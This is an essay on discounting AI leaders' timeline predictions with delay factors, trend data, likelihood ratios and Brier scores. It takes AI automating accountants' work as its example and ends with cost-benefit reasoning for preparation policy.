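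Two of the measured rates are uncertain. The 38% rate could be as high as 69% if early arrivals counted as successes, which would raise the equal-weights result to 33%. The 33% rate for company leaders comes from one success in four claims, adjusted by Laplace's rule. That success was a forecast by Demis Hassabis that another company fulfilled.

### Turn the date into a range of dates

A probability for July 2029 doesn't cover later dates. To estimate those, a forecaster can use a delay factor, which is the time an event took divided by the time forecast. Benjamin Todd's rule of thumb is that what AI company leaders expected in six months took six to 18 months, a delay factor of 1 to 3. Applying that factor to a two-year claim gives a range from December 2028 to December 2032.

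To get probabilities from the range, suppose that one claim in ten arrives before the low end and one in ten after the high end. Todd gives no such percentages, so this is illustrative. Delays multiply, so the natural middle of a range from a to b is √(ab), not the ordinary average. If the logarithm of the delay factor follows a bell curve, the chance that the event happens by a factor f is

Φ( (ln f − ln √(ab)) / σ ), where σ = ln(b/a) / 2.56

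Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. For a range of 1 to 3, the middle is 1.73, which puts the median date in May 2030. The formula gives a 25% chance that the factor is at most 1.3, the limit under the on-schedule rule. This is close to the 26% from the equal-weights mix, though the two methods aren't fully independent because both use the record of company leaders.

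| Level | Delay factor | Basis | Range of dates | Median | By July 2029 | By end of 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 0.8 to 2 | Illustrative | July 2028 to December 2030 | June 2029 | 53% | 97% |
| Deployment | 1 to 3 | Measured on short-range claims | December 2028 to December 2032 | May 2030 | 25% | 80% |
| Transformation | 2 to 8 | Illustrative | December 2030 to December 2042 | December 2034 | 2% | 19% |

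The capability range starts below 1 because AI has often gained abilities earlier than forecast. The transformation range is longer because past delays were longer. Someone who predicted in 1881 that electricity would transform factories within ten years would have needed to multiply that time by 4. Waymo's 2018 promise of a million trips a day by about 2022 has already taken more than twice as long as planned.

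A delay factor assumes that the event will eventually happen, so these figures are too high for anyone who thinks it might not. Of the ten promises about fusion and driverless cars in the section on hype cycles, three have not come true. If the forecaster allows a 30% chance that AI never does most of accountants' work, every probability in the table is multiplied by 0.7. The chance of deployment by July 2029 becomes 18%, and the chance of transformation by the end of 2031 becomes 13%.

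The range also depends on reading Todd's rule as a multiple. If leaders were instead late by up to a year, whatever date they name, the range for deployment would end in December 2029 rather than December 2032. If every delay from zero to 12 months were equally likely, the claim would have a 60% chance of being on schedule.

Lifland and Kokotajlo found a smaller delay for *AI 2027*. In the scenario, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. They divided those times by the measured pace of progress, which was 65% of the scenario's pace, and got a range of late 2027 to mid-2029. They then moved the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expect computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in future. They later estimated the pace at 75%, which gives a delay factor of 1.3.

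Forecasters should not apply a company leader's delay factor to everyone's predictions. Experts and superforecasters have mostly underestimated how fast AI would improve, so pushing their dates back would make them less accurate. Respondents to AI Digest's survey expected the best AI to score 60% on a test of simple computer tasks by the end of 2025, but it scored 72.6%. Ajeya Cotra published forecasts for 2026 on 14 January, and a month later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence), she judged her software engineering forecasts much too conservative.

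### When to drop the discount

The delay factor makes up for what the forecaster doesn't know, and a measured trend on the right kind of work can replace it. Suppose AI can do 10% of accountants' hours of work without help in December 2026. If that share doubled every year, it would pass 50% on schedule, in about April 2029. If it grew by half every year, it would pass 50% in late 2030. A forecaster with two or three years of such measurements no longer needs to know how late company leaders' predictions usually are.

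It is hard to find a trend that describes real work. According to the LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year*, the METR time horizon was growing about tenfold a year in early 2026, up from about threefold before 2024. Epoch AI warns in *Have AI capabilities accelerated* that the acceleration since 2024 may be smaller for tasks whose answers are hard to check.

Work inside AI companies suggests that the gap between benchmark estimates and performance on real work is large. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates of the METR time horizon at 80% success with the task lengths that OpenAI and Google measured on their own researchers' work. For the same models, the METR-based estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The gap was wider against the best models of 1 September 2026, whose estimated time horizon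 was 26.7 hours, compared with about 12 minutes at OpenAI.

Naam's estimates come from converting scores on a general index of AI ability into time horizons, and are not METR's own results. Some of the tasks given to AI may have been impossible for anyone. But a gap that large is unlikely to come entirely from the method. A METR paper, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes these abilities as getting harder to measure. For accountants, the useful trend would be the share of real accounts that AI completes without help, not its scores on an accounting exam.

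A working demonstration should also reduce the discount, but only if failed claims usually lacked a similar one. Early self-driving cars worked in demonstrations, yet the forecasts of their arrival were still wrong. An AI system that kept ordinary clients' books unaided for a year, with outside auditors counting the errors, would be much better evidence. If that evidence had a likelihood ratio of 4, it would raise the chance of deployment on schedule from 26% to 58%.

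The last useful kind of evidence is an intermediate target that the claimant set in advance and met on time. In autumn 2025 OpenAI set itself the goals of building an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, that it had reached the first goal, which is a better record than the ITER fusion reactor's. The company defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

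This deserves only moderate weight. OpenAI chose the target, defined it and judged the result. In the six months before the report, people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that between March and October the share that agents finished unaided rose from 13% to 35% for tasks of this length, and from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours. The mix of tasks changed over that time, so researchers may also have become better at choosing what to hand over.

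Suppose companies that will meet their final target meet the intermediate one 80% of the time, and companies that will miss it do so 50% of the time. Meeting the intermediate target then has a likelihood ratio of 1.6, which would raise a 25% chance of meeting the final target to 35%. Meeting a second and third target on time would be stronger evidence, especially if outsiders judged the results. This evidence doesn't automatically apply to accounting, because an AI company can reorganise its own research much more easily than it can reorganise thousands of accounting firms.

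### Score the forecast afterwards

A forecaster who adjusts other people's claims should check whether the adjustments help. The usual measure is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A score of 0 is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

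If the claim about accountants fails, a forecast of 26% scores (0.26 − 0)² = 0.07, and a forecast of 90% scores (0.90 − 0)² = 0.81.

If it comes true, the 26% scores (0.26 − 1)² = 0.55, and the 90% scores (0.90 − 1)² = 0.01.

Because the errors are squared, exaggerating in either direction makes the expected score worse. If the true chance is 26%, a forecaster who says 26% has an expected score of 0.19. One who rounds down to zero can expect 0.26, and one who repeats the announcer's 90% can expect 0.60.

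The Brier score separates forecasters less well when they all thought an event very unlikely. On the 2022 tournament's question about gold at the Mathematical Olympiad, the superforecasters' 2.3% scores 0.95 and the AI experts' 8.6% scores 0.84. These scores look almost equally bad, although the experts' probability was 3.7 times as high. Likelihood ratios are also worth comparing for rare events.

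A single score is weak evidence of a forecast's quality, because even a good forecast can score badly. Forecasters learn more by scoring each level of a claim at several dates, such as the ends of 2028, 2029 and 2031. They should also score a simple method on the same questions, such as always using the success rate of past claims. If that method scores as well, the adjustments added nothing. But forecasts about the same claim tend to succeed or fail together, so ten scores for forecasts about accountants provide far less evidence than ten for forecasts about unrelated subjects.

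### What a wrong forecast costs

A low probability can still justify action. Suppose an accountants' association could spend $2 million on new training courses, and that its members would lose $20 million if AI transformed the profession before they were ready. Preparation is worthwhile if

probability × loss avoided > cost of preparing

or, in this case, if the probability is above 2/20, which is 10%. The chance of transformation by the end of 2031, after allowing for the possibility that it never comes, was 13%, so the courses are worth paying for. The chance by July 2029 was about 1%, which doesn't justify an emergency programme. All these amounts are illustrative, and the answer is sensitive to them. If the courses would prevent only half of the loss, the threshold rises to 20% and the association should wait.

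Sarma and colleagues apply similar reasoning to governments, and recommend timing each kind of policy differently. Security measures should depend on what models can do, because a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen poses a risk as soon as it exists. Support for research should continue regardless of forecasts, since stopping and restarting it is expensive. Help for workers can wait until effects on jobs and wages are visible, but governments have to prepare to deliver it years earlier, because changes to unemployment insurance and retraining need laws and staff.

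RAND also suggests two developments that should make planners reconsider any assumption that advanced AI is far off: AI that completes software projects lasting several weeks on its own, and AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research. The second is easier to track. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervised, and some of the ratings came from Claude itself, so the figure doesn't quite match RAND's criterion. But a share that rose this much in six months could pass 50% soon.

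Sarma and colleagues recommend that such thresholds prompt a reassessment rather than trigger a fixed response. AI has already passed professional exams and saturated tests meant to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy much. People argue about what a milestone means when it arrives, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully specify beforehand. The recommendation is sensible, but a threshold that only prompts discussion is easy to ignore, so planners should at least settle who has to reassess, and by when.

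The main objection to acting on small probabilities is that almost any precaution can be justified if the imagined loss is large enough. Sarma and colleagues take this objection seriously. Money spent on a speculative danger cannot be spent on present problems, and badly designed rules can favour large companies and discourage research that nobody will ever know was abandoned. Planners tend to underrate these drawbacks because they are spread out and hard to see.

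Repeated alarms also wear people out. An association that acts whenever the chance is 13% should expect between six and seven false alarms for each real one. At $2 million each time, it would spend about $15 million, including the real case, to avoid a loss of $20 million, which is still worthwhile. But if members have stopped listening by then and the courses prevent only half the loss, the association will have spent $15 million to save $10 million. The US Army did worse. It lost about $18 billion on Future Combat Systems and ended up without a working brigade.

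Forecasters can reduce this problem by stating a probability instead of raising an alarm, and planners can do so by spending in stages. The association could pay $200,000 now to design the courses and track how much real accounting work AI completes unaided, then pay for the rest only if the trend continues. Six or seven false alarms would then cost less than $1.5 million.

The same choice arises in a current dispute over AI policy. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination. The think tank IFP found empirical support for rapid progress towards full automation, but was much less certain how far it would speed up AI or how dangerous it would be. It still judged some preparation worthwhile. Building the capacity to slow research has far smaller downsides than using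 it, so a government could reasonably build it even if a near-term transformation were too unlikely to justify a slowdown.
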